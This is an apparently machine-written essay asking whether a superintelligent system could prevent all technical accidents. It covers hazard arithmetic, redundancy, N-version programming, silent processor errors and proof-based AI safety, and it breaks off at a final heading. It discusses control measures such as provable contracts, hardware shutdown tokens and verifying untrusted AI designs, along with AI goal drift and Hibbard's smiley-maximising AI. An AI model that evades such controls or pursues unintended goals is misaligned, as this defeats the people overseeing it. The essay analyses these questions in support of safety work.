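# Can a superintelligent system prevent all technical accidents, and what would that require of its designers?

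## What counts as a technical accident, and what a guarantee would have to promise

A superintelligent system is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, though physics and mathematics still limit what it can do. Nobody has built one. People often hope that a system much better at engineering than any engineer would also be much better at avoiding accidents. Whether it could avoid *all* of them is harder to answer, and much of the disagreement depends on what "accident" and "all" mean.

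Definitions of superintelligence differ in how far above humans they set the bar. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, take the extreme case: a system with arbitrarily high cognitive ability and as much computing power and memory as one likes, limited only by the laws of physics. This definition is useful for arguing that limits exist, because whatever the extreme system cannot do, no weaker system can do either. But a proof that the extreme system could prevent every accident would be of little use in judging the first merely superhuman system that a laboratory switches on. Anyone who claims that a superintelligent system can prevent all accidents therefore has to state how much ability they assume it has.

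A technical accident is harm that nobody intended and that happens because a system does not work as its designers believed it would.

### Misuse, wrong goals and blame

The words "nobody intended" exclude misuse. If a criminal gets a language model to write a convincing fraudulent email, the harm is intended, and the model may be working perfectly. A good deal of harm is neither misuse nor accident. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of AI that destabilizes nuclear deterrence. This could happen even if no government wanted it and every machine involved met its specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. A system that prevented all technical accidents would not reduce that danger.

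The other half of the definition excludes a system that competently pursues a goal its designers should never have chosen. This distinction between technical and philosophical failure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006). In a technical failure, an AI does not work the way its designers think it does, because they have misunderstood their own code. In a philosophical failure, the designers build the wrong thing, so that even complete success would help nobody. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that someone programs to bring about a favourite political system, sincerely believing that people will be happy under it.

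In the usual illustration of technical failure, army researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It does well on pictures they held back from training but no better than chance in the field, because all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise clouds. The story may well be apocryphal, as Yudkowsky himself warns. The philosopher Colin Allen, in his commentary on Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), complained that he had been hearing it for 25 years, and that the two kinds of failure are about as much use to an engineer as "buy low, sell high" is to an investor. That is a fair complaint about design advice, but the distinction is still useful here because it separates failures that better engineering could in principle remove from those that would remain even if the engineering were flawless.

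Yudkowsky calls the border between technical and philosophical failure thin and says that a single project can fail in both ways. He would blame the political-system example on a lack of technical knowledge, since a programmer who understood the mathematics of decision-making would have given the AI an end to pursue and let it revise its beliefs about the means.

Yudkowsky's own example of technical failure shows the problem better. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed giving intelligent machines an inborn love of humans. Designers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in faces and voices, then make the result the basic motive of a more powerful machine. Yudkowsky asked whether such a system would count a microscopic picture of a smiley as a smiling human, and so fill the galaxy with microscopic smileys. Hibbard replied in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that the scenario contradicts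 itself, because it requires an AI clever enough to take control of the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

If the scenario is read as a perceptual mistake, Hibbard is right that a superintelligent system would not make it. But the system could tell the two apart and still be motivated to produce whatever the old face-recogniser scores highly. It would then be pursuing its goal competently, without any malfunction. The result would still be a technical accident by the definition above, and not just a wrong goal, because the designers believed they had built something that cared about human happiness and were wrong about how it worked.

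A bad outcome is a technical accident if the system did something its designers did not expect, even if it was skillfully pursuing a goal they never meant to give it. If the system did what they expected, the designers made a bad choice. Making the system more intelligent helps prevent accidents caused by bugs or overlooked cracks in a weld, but it does not obviously help with an unintended goal that the system has no reason to regard as a mistake.

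An accident can still be someone's fault. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible. Another participant in that discussion wanted to place negligent but unintended harm somewhere between accident and misuse. A definition based on intention and belief doesn't need that extra category, because it already counts such harm as an accident. It does exclude side effects that the designers expected and accepted, such as the routine exhaust of a power station. A meltdown to which they had assigned a one-in-a-million chance still counts as an accident, because they knew it was possible but believed the plant would run.

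### The system itself, and the things it builds

A superintelligent system could have accidents in its own operation. Training can leave it with a rule that held for every training example but fails elsewhere, as in the tank story. Its memory can become corrupted, its code can contain bugs, and it can stop working. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* lists several dozen catastrophe scenarios, including one in which an advanced AI halts late in its development because of a technical glitch. Such a halt could do harm if the world had come to depend on the system.

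Self-modification adds a source of failure that ordinary machines don't have. A system that can rewrite its own code might make a mistake in doing so, even if its goals are good. Yudkowsky raises this worry and suggests machine-checked proof of each change as a remedy. But if a change introduces a fault, the faulty version then checks the next change.

Accidents can also happen in the things a superintelligent system builds. The same definition applies, with the system as the designer, so a reactor it designs has an accident if the reactor does not work as the system believed it would. Extra intelligence ought to help most with this kind of accident, since a better engineer makes fewer false assumptions about pumps and steel. It helps less with software and organisms than with a reactor, which stays where its builders put it. Software spreads into settings its designer never considered, and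 organisms reproduce and mutate, so what eventually does the harm may not be what anyone designed.

The two places are also connected. A flaw in the system's own reasoning about metal fatigue would affect every bridge it designs and every inspection it runs on those bridges. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several supposedly independent safeguards. A claim that a superintelligent system will keep its reactors safe therefore depends on a claim about the system itself, which is harder to establish.

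### Three strengths of "prevent all"

A guarantee is a justified claim that accidents cannot happen, or that their probability stays below a stated bound. A system might prevent every accident for a thousand years without anyone having a guarantee, either because it was lucky or because its design was sound but nobody could check it. Some arguments against prevention are really arguments that people could not know the system was safe. That is a serious objection to trusting the system, but it is not evidence that the system will fail.

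"Prevents all technical accidents" can then mean at least three things:

1. Accidents are impossible. The probability is exactly zero, in every period and for every harm.
2. The total probability of an accident, over the whole lifetime of the system, stays below some bound, say one in a million.
3. The guarantee covers catastrophic accidents only (with a probability of zero, or below a bound) and puts up with the rest.

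If the first claim, that accidents are impossible, is true, so are the other two, but they can still be true if it is false. Suppose a critic shows that for any computer, however well shielded, some pattern of cosmic-ray strikes would corrupt its memory without setting off an alarm. This refutes the claim of impossibility. But the second claim could still hold, because the critic hasn't shown how often the pattern occurs. The third could also hold, because the critic hasn't shown whether the corrupted memory would lead to a misspelled word or an escaped pathogen.

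To refute a bound on total probability, the critic must show that the chance of an accident cannot go below some level, whatever the designer does. To refute the catastrophes-only claim, the critic must show that ordinary failure can lead to disaster by a route that no design can close off. Both are much harder than finding one possible failure.

Ordinary engineering relies almost entirely on the weaker kinds of guarantee. Yudkowsky gives the example of a bridge that engineers certify for vehicles of up to 30 tons. They need to know what this bridge will bear, not what every conceivable structure would, and they chose its design with that in mind. They don't need to know the exact load at which it would fail, because a safety margin lets them correctly claim that it will hold at least 30 tons. People still find that claim useful even though an asteroid could hit the bridge.

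Optimists can confuse preventing catastrophes with preventing all accidents as easily as critics can. Showing that a superintelligent system could make catastrophes extremely rare would be valuable, but it would not show that the system prevents all accidents. The claim about catastrophes also requires a line between large failures and small ones, and small failures can become large.

### The arithmetic of a lifetime

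The second strength speaks of a whole lifetime, and small chances add up over a lifetime in ways that are easy to misjudge. The quantity to watch is the hazard rate, the chance of an accident per unit of time given that none has happened yet. Write p₁ for the hazard in the first period, p₂ for the second, and so on. The chance of getting through n periods without an accident is the product

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

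Each p is conditional on there having been no accident in earlier periods, so the formula does not assume that the periods are independent.

If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident each day, the chance of at least one accident in a century (about 36,500 days) is 1 − 0.999999^36,500, or about 3.6%. That chance reaches 50% after about 1,900 years and 97% after 10,000. If a thousand copies run at once, each with the same daily risk and failing independently, the average wait for the first accident is under three years. Risk can also accumulate with each rewrite of a system's own code. A system that rewrites itself 10,000 times, with a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious error each time, has about a 63% chance of making at least one.

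If the hazard stays constant at any level above zero, an accident is eventually certain, because the chance of having avoided one shrinks towards zero. Yudkowsky gives the example of humans who never age. They would still die in accidents eventually, and to live a million years they would have to make their yearly chance of a fatal accident so close to zero that they could not cross the street. Keeping the total risk over a million years to 1% requires a yearly hazard of about one in a hundred million.

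But the hazard doesn't have to stay constant. Suppose it is 1% in the first year and halves every year. The chance of ever having an accident is then about 1.99%. It can't exceed the sum of the yearly chances, 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, which is 2%. In general, as long as no single period brings certain failure, a system has some chance of running forever without an accident if and only if its hazards add up to a finite number.

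Even if the hazard falls every year, an accident can still be certain eventually. This happens if the hazard is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, because the sum of these hazards grows without limit.

| Hazard rate | Chance of an accident within 100 years | Within a million years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per year, constant | 63% | practically 100% | certain |
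| One in a million per day, constant | 3.6% | practically 100% | certain |
| 1% in year one, then 1% divided by the number of the year | 5.1% | 13% | certain |
| 1% in year one, halving every year | 1.99% | 1.99% | 1.99% |

An accident is certain eventually for the system in the third row, but it would take nearly 10³⁰ years to reach a 50% chance of one. The argument that any nonzero risk eventually leads to an accident is valid for a constant hazard, but it has force only against a system that people mean to run indefinitely. For a system they will retire after 50 years, the relevant figure is the total hazard over those 50 years.

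A different limit applies sooner, because the formula uses the true hazards and designers have only estimates. Suppose they calculate a lifetime risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation rests on a mistake and the real risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about one in ten thousand, which is a hundred thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible mistake, so refining the design further would hardly reduce it.

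There are five positions on which of these guarantees, if any, a superintelligent system could meet. Two are that some guarantee is possible. In the engineering position, a capable enough designer can push the hazard as low as anyone wants and keep it falling, with the aim of bounding total probability. The proof position aims for the stronger guarantee, impossibility, by specifying what the system must never do and proving mathematically that it never does it. The other three positions are that no guarantee is possible. The argument from logic is that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it is safe. The argument from physics, which Heninger and Johnson make about prediction, is that tiny uncertainties in some physical systems grow until no intelligence can predict what will happen next. The last argument, drawn from the study of industrial disasters and especially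 the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on "normal accidents", is that systems with enough interacting parts will fail in ways nobody foresaw, however carefully people run them.

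## The case that a capable enough engineer can make accidents as rare as it likes

The engineering position starts from the ordinary causes of accidents. Someone didn't know that a steel turns brittle in the cold, skipped an inspection to meet a deadline, missed an alarm because they were tired, or knew about a flaw but decided that fixing it cost too much. A superintelligent system would know more about steel, could inspect faster and would not get tired. It would also make safety measures cheaper, so people would buy more of them. If it can keep finding improvements, and each one removes a decent share of the remaining accidents, the hazard rate keeps falling. By the earlier lifetime arithmetic, if the rate falls fast enough, the total risk stays small however long the system runs.

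The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed an early version of this hope in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve. He also thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could then help with the risks of advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it without that help and then survive superintelligence as well.

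Bostrom's example of a nanotechnology risk is misuse, in war or terrorism. The argument should also apply to accidents, perhaps more easily, since accidents, unlike terrorism, don't involve someone trying to defeat the safeguards. But Bostrom also warned that artificial minds might avoid some human errors while making others that "not even the most hapless human would make". One way he said superintelligence could end in disaster is that a well-meaning team of programmers gets the goal system badly wrong.

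Greater ability also doesn't reduce all four ordinary causes. It reduces ignorance and inattention, but haste and cost depend partly on whoever gives the orders. A system told to finish by Friday can be in a hurry at any level of intelligence.

Still, a guarantee needs more than a general hope that cleverer engineers have fewer accidents. No engineer can make a perfect part, because metal wears and radiation flips bits. The engineering case therefore depends on building a nearly perfect whole from imperfect parts, which engineers have known how to do since the 1950s.

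### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann worked on this problem in lectures at the California Institute of Technology in 1952, later published as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1956). In his model, as Gács (1986) describes it, every component has some constant probability of failing, so no part can be assumed to work.

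The basic trick is to do everything three times and take a majority vote. Suppose each part gives a wrong answer with probability p, and the parts fail independently. The vote goes wrong if exactly two parts fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. Together that makes 3p² − 2p³. With p = 0.001, a vote of three parts fails about 3 times in a million, over three hundred times less often than one part. Three such groups can then vote among themselves. That takes nine parts and brings the failure rate down to about 27 in a trillion. (Voting only helps if p is below one half. Three parts that are usually wrong will outvote the truth more often than one part would miss it.)

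This calculation assumes a perfect voter. If the device that counts the votes errs once in a thousand times, the final answer is wrong at least about that often, however many parts feed into it. Von Neumann avoided this by replacing the single final voter with many small ones. Each signal travels on a bundle of wires, and its value is whatever most of the wires carry. Each voter takes input from three wires and feeds one wire of the next bundle. At any moment some voters are wrong, but the others correct the errors.

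If a fraction η of the wires is wrong and each voter errs with probability ε, the fraction wrong after one round of voting is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε is above one sixth, the bundle decays into noise. If ε is below one sixth, a bundle that starts out mostly right stays mostly right. With ε = 0.001, for example, it settles at about one wrong wire in a thousand. The chance that most of the wires are wrong at the same moment also falls exponentially as wires are added. *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018) therefore concludes that enough redundancy drives the probability of error to zero.

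The parts have to be good enough to begin with, though. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his own findings, because acceptable reliability required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. This is much less of a problem for a designer working with transistors, which fail far less often than the theory allows.

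Tripling everything is also wasteful, and an error-correcting code can protect stored data with fewer extra bits. One of the simplest, the Hamming code, protects four bits of data with three check bits. Each check bit records whether the number of ones in a certain group of three data bits is odd or even. The groups overlap so that every possible single flip, in data or check bits, makes a different combination of checks fail. A computer can therefore use the failed checks to identify which bit to flip back. The code uses seven bits where triple storage would use twelve. Codes for longer messages save proportionally more space, and Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem shows that a fixed proportion of extra bits can make the chance of error as small as anyone wants, provided the message is long enough.

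None of this works if the machine just sits there. As Gács points out, stored information decays and something must actively maintain it.

### Keeping a goal intact for a billion years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the boldest use of these results in *AGI and lock-in*, which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed goals without any loss, and to build institutions that pursue those goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They assume AI at about human level, so a superintelligent system could presumably do at least as well. Their argument applies here to one kind of accident, an unintended change in a system's own memory or aims.

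A commenter in the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* asked how much extra storage a petabyte of data would need for a 99% chance of surviving a billion years without an error. The reply started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 flips per hundred billion bits per day. In the scheme it described, the computer stores several copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day.

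| Copies of each bit | Outcome after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each bit has a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | A million or more errors in the petabyte |
| 5 | 99.99% chance that the whole petabyte is intact |

Earthquakes and clumsy technicians can destroy a whole drive, so the calculation assumes the data is stored at five sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day, and somebody replaces lost data within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one site is always working. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage. Another participant worried that a civilization using 96% of its storage for redundancy would lose out to its competitors. The reply was that only a few crucial files need this many copies.

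Computation is harder to protect from errors than storage because errors can build up from one step to the next, but the extra hardware it needs is still manageable. Forethought's 2023 edition of *AGI and Lock-in* states that holding the error rate constant over w operations requires the hardware to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of w. Squaring the number of operations therefore roughly doubles the redundancy each one needs.

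These numbers seem right for bits, but they rest on two main assumptions, both stated in the paper. The first is that the computer works with discrete numbers, as nearly all computers do. The second is that errors occur independently, which according to the paper is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but false for anything big. A meteor would hit all of a computer's bits at once, and no code inside that computer would help. The storage calculation also depends on a working civilization to supply electricity and replace old drives.

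But preserving every bit of a system does not guarantee that its behaviour stays the same, because the system has to learn, and what it learns could change its goals. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest several remedies. An institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision, have many systems with slightly different backgrounds vote on it, or, in the extreme case, stop doing philosophy. They call the case for storing information solid and the case for keeping systems faithful "somewhat less certain", and they acknowledge that they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

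A critic in the discussion of *The Control Problem* makes the objection more bluntly. Someone there had proposed that an aligned AI could design a successor with enough error-correcting code to stay uncorrupted until the heat death of the universe. The critic replied that this attributes a "magical quality" to error correction across levels of abstraction. That seems right about codes. A code can repair a bit because the check bits record what the bit used to be, but there is no such record of the correct opinion about a new kind of reactor. The critic hasn't ruled out that something other than the mathematics of codes could do the equivalent job at the higher level.

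Error correction also preserves any mistakes in the original. If Hibbard's machine had learned to value pictures of smileys, five copies at five sites would keep it valuing them for a billion years.

### When the copies fail together

The argument so far depends on parts failing independently, and real parts often don't. An aircraft once crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Even a small amount of this common-cause failure is enough to invalidate the calculation.

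Take the three parts from before, each failing once in a thousand times, and suppose that 1% of those failures come from a cause that hits all three. The shared cause strikes 10 times in a million. Independent failures still defeat the vote about 3 times in a million, so the total is about 13, and more than three quarters of it comes from the shared cause. Adding parts hardly helps:

| Share of failures that hit every part | Three parts, failures per million | Five parts, failures per million |
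|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 13 | 10 |
| 10% | 102 | 100 |

Going from three parts to five makes system failures three hundred times rarer if the parts never fail from a shared cause. But if even 1% of part failures have a shared cause, the two extra parts prevent less than a quarter of system failures, and a thousand parts would do no better than five.

Engineers have to find out by experiment how large the shared portion is in practice. Worn-out pumps mostly fail at different times. Software doesn't wear out, and copies of one program contain the same bugs. Engineers who wanted redundant software therefore used N-version programming, in which different teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. This gives the full benefit of redundancy only if the teams make different mistakes, and most people working on it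 assumed that they would.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked separately, from a specification that had been debugged in an earlier experiment. To be accepted, each version had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and checked the results against a heavily tested reference program.

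Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced roughly 130 such cases. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

Most of the faults had subtle causes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is fine in pure geometry but wrong on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of all the faults turned up in at least two versions, and the shared ones appeared across the universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer of the 27 also made several of the common mistakes. Different people make the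 same mistakes because some parts of a problem are hard.

Knight and Leveson said explicitly that this result doesn't mean N-version programming fails, though it is sometimes read that way, and their counts support them. An average version failed about 700 times in a million. For three versions picked at random and voting on the complete output, the published table implies an average of about 37 failures in a million. Voting therefore made the software about 19 times more reliable, but independent failures would have made it over 600 times more reliable. Anyone who certified the system assuming independence would have understated its failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

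The exact numbers call for some caution because the programmers were students, the programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and the experiment used only one programming problem. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment strongly enough that its designers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Nearly twenty years later, Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic. But an unsettled debate is not enough to support the engineering position, which depends on shared faults being extremely rare, and in this experiment they were common.

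### Processors that miscalculate without warning

Hardware is mostly the easy case, as expected, but the billion-year calculation leaves out one awkward kind of fault. A processor with a slight manufacturing defect can get a particular computation wrong without raising an alarm. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* reports that Meta found silent errors in about one in a thousand devices and attributes them to the silicon, not cosmic rays. In one case, a simple calculation in a database returned zero, and Meta lost rows of data. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Silent Data Errors Are So Hard To Find* gives a similar rate of up to 1,000 defective processors per million.

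The company's engineers, quoted in Blocks and Files, describe the failures as "reproducible and not transient". Repeating a calculation will expose an error caused by a cosmic ray, which flips a bit once. But a defective processor can give the same wrong answer three times running, so this kind of redundancy will miss the error even if the three results are put to a vote.

The remedy is to run the calculation on three different processors. If one processor in a thousand is defective, the chance of picking at least two bad ones is again about 3 in a million, and even then both would have to get the same calculation wrong. Because these are random defects and not design errors, it is much safer to assume independence here than it was for the student programmers. But no alarm shows which calculations need checking, so the operator has to run every calculation on three processors or accept some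 risk.

Operators usually test the processors instead. Meta (2022) described two methods, one that tests machines while they are out of service and a faster one that runs short tests alongside live work. Within 15 days, the short tests catch 70% of the corruptions that the slower method takes about six months to find, but they miss the other 30%. These figures exclude defects that both methods miss. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, studied more than a million processors and also found that traditional techniques are ineffective at detecting the problem.

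Silent corruption is still an open problem in 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability*, which promotes monitoring circuits inside the chip, cites a paper from the Open Compute Project, an industry group, that describes the problem as unresolved and its impact on AI systems as critical. Still, the engineering position looks strong on this sort of problem, because people understand the cause, an expensive remedy exists, and a better engineer could plausibly provide it cheaply.

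### How different can one mind's designs be?

Defenders of the engineering position have a good answer to the experiment with student programmers. The experimenters kept the students apart but did nothing else to make their programs differ. Knight and Leveson themselves noted that hardware designers don't rely on luck in this way. These designers look for ways redundant parts could fail together and change the design to remove them.

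A superintelligent system could build independent backups on a scale no human team could afford. It could write a thousand control programs using different mathematics, run them on chips from different factories, and back them up with a valve that contains no software and opens when it gets hot. Cost used to be the main obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that language models have already made programs cheap enough for people to start experimenting with many versions again.

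The system could also avoid relying on a majority. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and if they disagreed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew fell back on other procedures. On the Swedish railways, a disagreement turned the signals red. If two independent programs each fail once in a thousand times, both fail together only once in a million, but the system stops unnecessarily about once in 500. That's a good trade-off for a train, but the method doesn't help when there is no safe way to stop, and it can't detect when both programs are wrong in the same way.

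The counterargument is that all this variety comes from one mind. Bostrom pointed out that artificial minds can be copied at almost no cost once the hardware exists, so the cheapest way to get a thousand reviewers is to run one reviewer a thousand times. These reviewers wouldn't be independent, because every copy would have the same blind spots. Using different designs helps only against the mistakes that their designer can imagine making. An earlier experiment with N-version programming used specifications in three different languages, but one person had written all three, and Knight and Leveson dismissed the independence as "syntactic only".

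The discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* contains a sharper example. A civilization of AIs has fixed the goal of producing as much happiness as possible, and one of them finds an argument for a new way of making happiness that is twice as efficient. The argument is wrong, but all the AIs share the flaw in reasoning that makes it convincing, so they all check it and approve. There is no corrupted data or disagreement to detect. A reply in the paper's defense was that a careful civilization could redo its thinking under many different conditions and have many different people and AIs review it. That would catch a mistake that depends on the order in which an AI hears the arguments, but not one that every reviewer makes under all conditions.

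Greater ability can even make redundancy less useful. In the earlier example, each part fails 1,000 times in a million, and 10 of those failures are shared. If a better engineer eliminates all the failures except the shared ones, each part becomes a hundred times more reliable, but the vote of three improves only from 13 failures in a million to 10. It is then no better than a single part, because every remaining failure hits all three together. Knight and Leveson offered a similar effect as one explanation for their result. They suggested that compilers and tests catch the odd, individual mistakes and leave behind the ones that everybody finds hard to see.

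None of this sets a minimum accident rate, because the shared failures have causes, and an engineer who finds a cause can remove it. But it does change what a defender of the engineering position has to show. To get from 13 failures in a million to one in a billion, the designer of those original parts must bring the shared portion down from one failure in a hundred to less than one in a million. That takes reviewers who differ in the ways that matter, such as people or separately trained AI systems, or physical barriers that work whether or not anyone's theory is correct, rather than more copies of the same part.

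Someone would also have to know that the portion was so small. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems need, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. A superintelligent engineer might well have better arguments, but people would need a way to check them without relying on another copy of the same system.

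## The case that mathematical proof can rule accidents out

People can check a mathematical proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Someone who doubts a superintelligent engineer's judgement about its own reactor could ask for a proof that the reactor stays within its limits, then run that proof through a small program that accepts only valid ones. Even if a thousand copies of the engineer shared the same blind spot, the program would still reject an invalid proof, because it doesn't rely on their judgement.

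*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) takes the boldest version of this position, that proof is the only route to a guarantee of control over advanced AI. It argues that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible. If designers can prove that a machine never does X, greater intelligence won't help the machine do X.

### Why a simple checker is enough

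A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Finding one is hard because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length, but checking one takes only a pass through the lines. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the Metamath proof system that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People would have to understand that checker and the specification, but not the proof or the AI that found it.

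Proponents of this approach expect AI to get much better at finding proofs. If a proof takes 40 yes-or-no choices, a blind search covers about a trillion possibilities. Splitting the proof into two independent lemmas of 20 choices each cuts that to about two million. Human mathematicians find such splits by intuition, and language models might learn to do the same.

The claim that proof is the *only* route to safety rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from them. Tegmark and Omohundro reason that because a computer has finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable adversary may find.

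Mathematical proof can rule out accidents in a machine that has been completely described. In principle, one could list every state the machine can reach, and if none of them were an accident, the list would be a proof. But a proof can exist without anyone having found it, and the list may be far too long to write, since a memory of 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. A proof also applies only to the machine as described. If the axioms leave out the chip's temperature, the proof doesn't show that the chip will work correctly when hot.

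### From code to hardware to contracts

The basic building block is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. It works in three steps:

1. The owner of a computer publishes a specification, for example that no program may read memory outside its own area.
2. Whoever supplies a program sends a proof that this program meets the specification.
3. The computer checks the proof against the code it received, and runs the code only if the proof is valid.

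The owner doesn't have to trust the supplier or the network. If somebody alters the program on the way, either the proof no longer holds for it or the altered program still obeys the rule.

Necula's proofs covered simple properties such as memory safety. Tegmark and Omohundro want similar proofs to cover the behaviour of whole AI systems. They expect those systems to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. A neural network would learn how to do a task, and other AI tools would then extract what it had learned and rewrite it as code with a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this needn't reduce performance, because neural networks are better at learning but other kinds of program can run just as fast. Nobody has yet done this extraction for anything like a large language model, and it may be the most speculative step in the plan.

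Omohundro describes a less demanding arrangement in the online discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. The AI stays a black box on an untrusted computer, and people accept a design from it only if it comes with a proof that it meets their specification. He adds that designers should ask for programs written with verification in mind, since no algorithm can determine the safety of every possible program.

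Software rules are only as strong as the machine that enforces them, so the next layer is provably compliant hardware. Such a graphics chip would be physically unable to run code without a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro say the rule would be like a law of physics for the software on the chip.

A provable contract extends the same idea to physical actions. Secure hardware inside a device checks a formal list of conditions before the device acts. A DNA synthesiser, for instance, might refuse any sequence without a regulator's cryptographic signature. If sensors detect someone trying to open the case, the device erases its keys. A "meta-contract" governs who may change the conditions. AI chips could also require a steady supply of digital tokens, so that a regulator could shut them down by stopping the supply.

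Most of these examples concern attackers, but the method should work at least as well against accidents. Unlike ordinary testing, a proof can cover every possible input, whether malicious or accidental, so it can rule out bugs that nobody anticipated.

But the guarantee is mostly about what the device will not do. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an adversary with enough energy can destroy any hardware, and that a device which disables itself under attack gives attackers a way to switch it off. A DNA synthesiser harms nobody by stopping, but a ventilator that stops may kill the patient without breaking any rule of the form "never do X".

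### Guaranteed safe AI

A larger group that included Tegmark and Omohundro turned these ideas into a general framework. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, require three components:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its environment;
- a safety specification, which states in terms of that model which effects are acceptable;
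- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification if the model is right.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, a proven upper limit on the probability that it does, or an estimate of such a limit that converges on the correct value with more computing. The framework therefore covers both the claim that accidents are impossible and the weaker claim that their total probability stays below a bound.

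Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would give if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A black-box simulator that learned from data |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models that people test against models from science |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have audited completely |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law |
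| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

A single system can use a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, so the model can include a set of actions the person might take, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for each of them. Specifications also range from the intuitions of a panel of judges to a complete statement of everything people want. Engineers already write specifications for narrow properties, such as a robot not hitting anything, but nobody knows how to write the complete one.

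An obvious worry is that the world model could be wrong. The framework's answer is to include that possibility in the guarantee. Suppose a system provably meets its specification in the model, and at each step there is at most a probability ε that the model is wrong. The system then stays safe for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is the earlier lifetime calculation with model errors in place of accidents, and it is just as demanding. A system that takes one step per second takes about 31.5 million steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees practically nothing after a year. A 99% guarantee for the year needs ε to be about one in three billion. The true risk could be much lower, because many model errors do no harm, but the guarantee doesn't include that extra safety.

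The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published, objects that this framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend that effort thinking directly about what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and it is a good reason to write the model down, though writing it down doesn't make it true.

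They also reply, less convincingly, that an AI that could seriously endanger people would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, accurate enough world models must be possible too. But a planner needs to predict only the one path it intends to take and can correct course along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every path the world might take.

### A tank that never exceeds 10 bar

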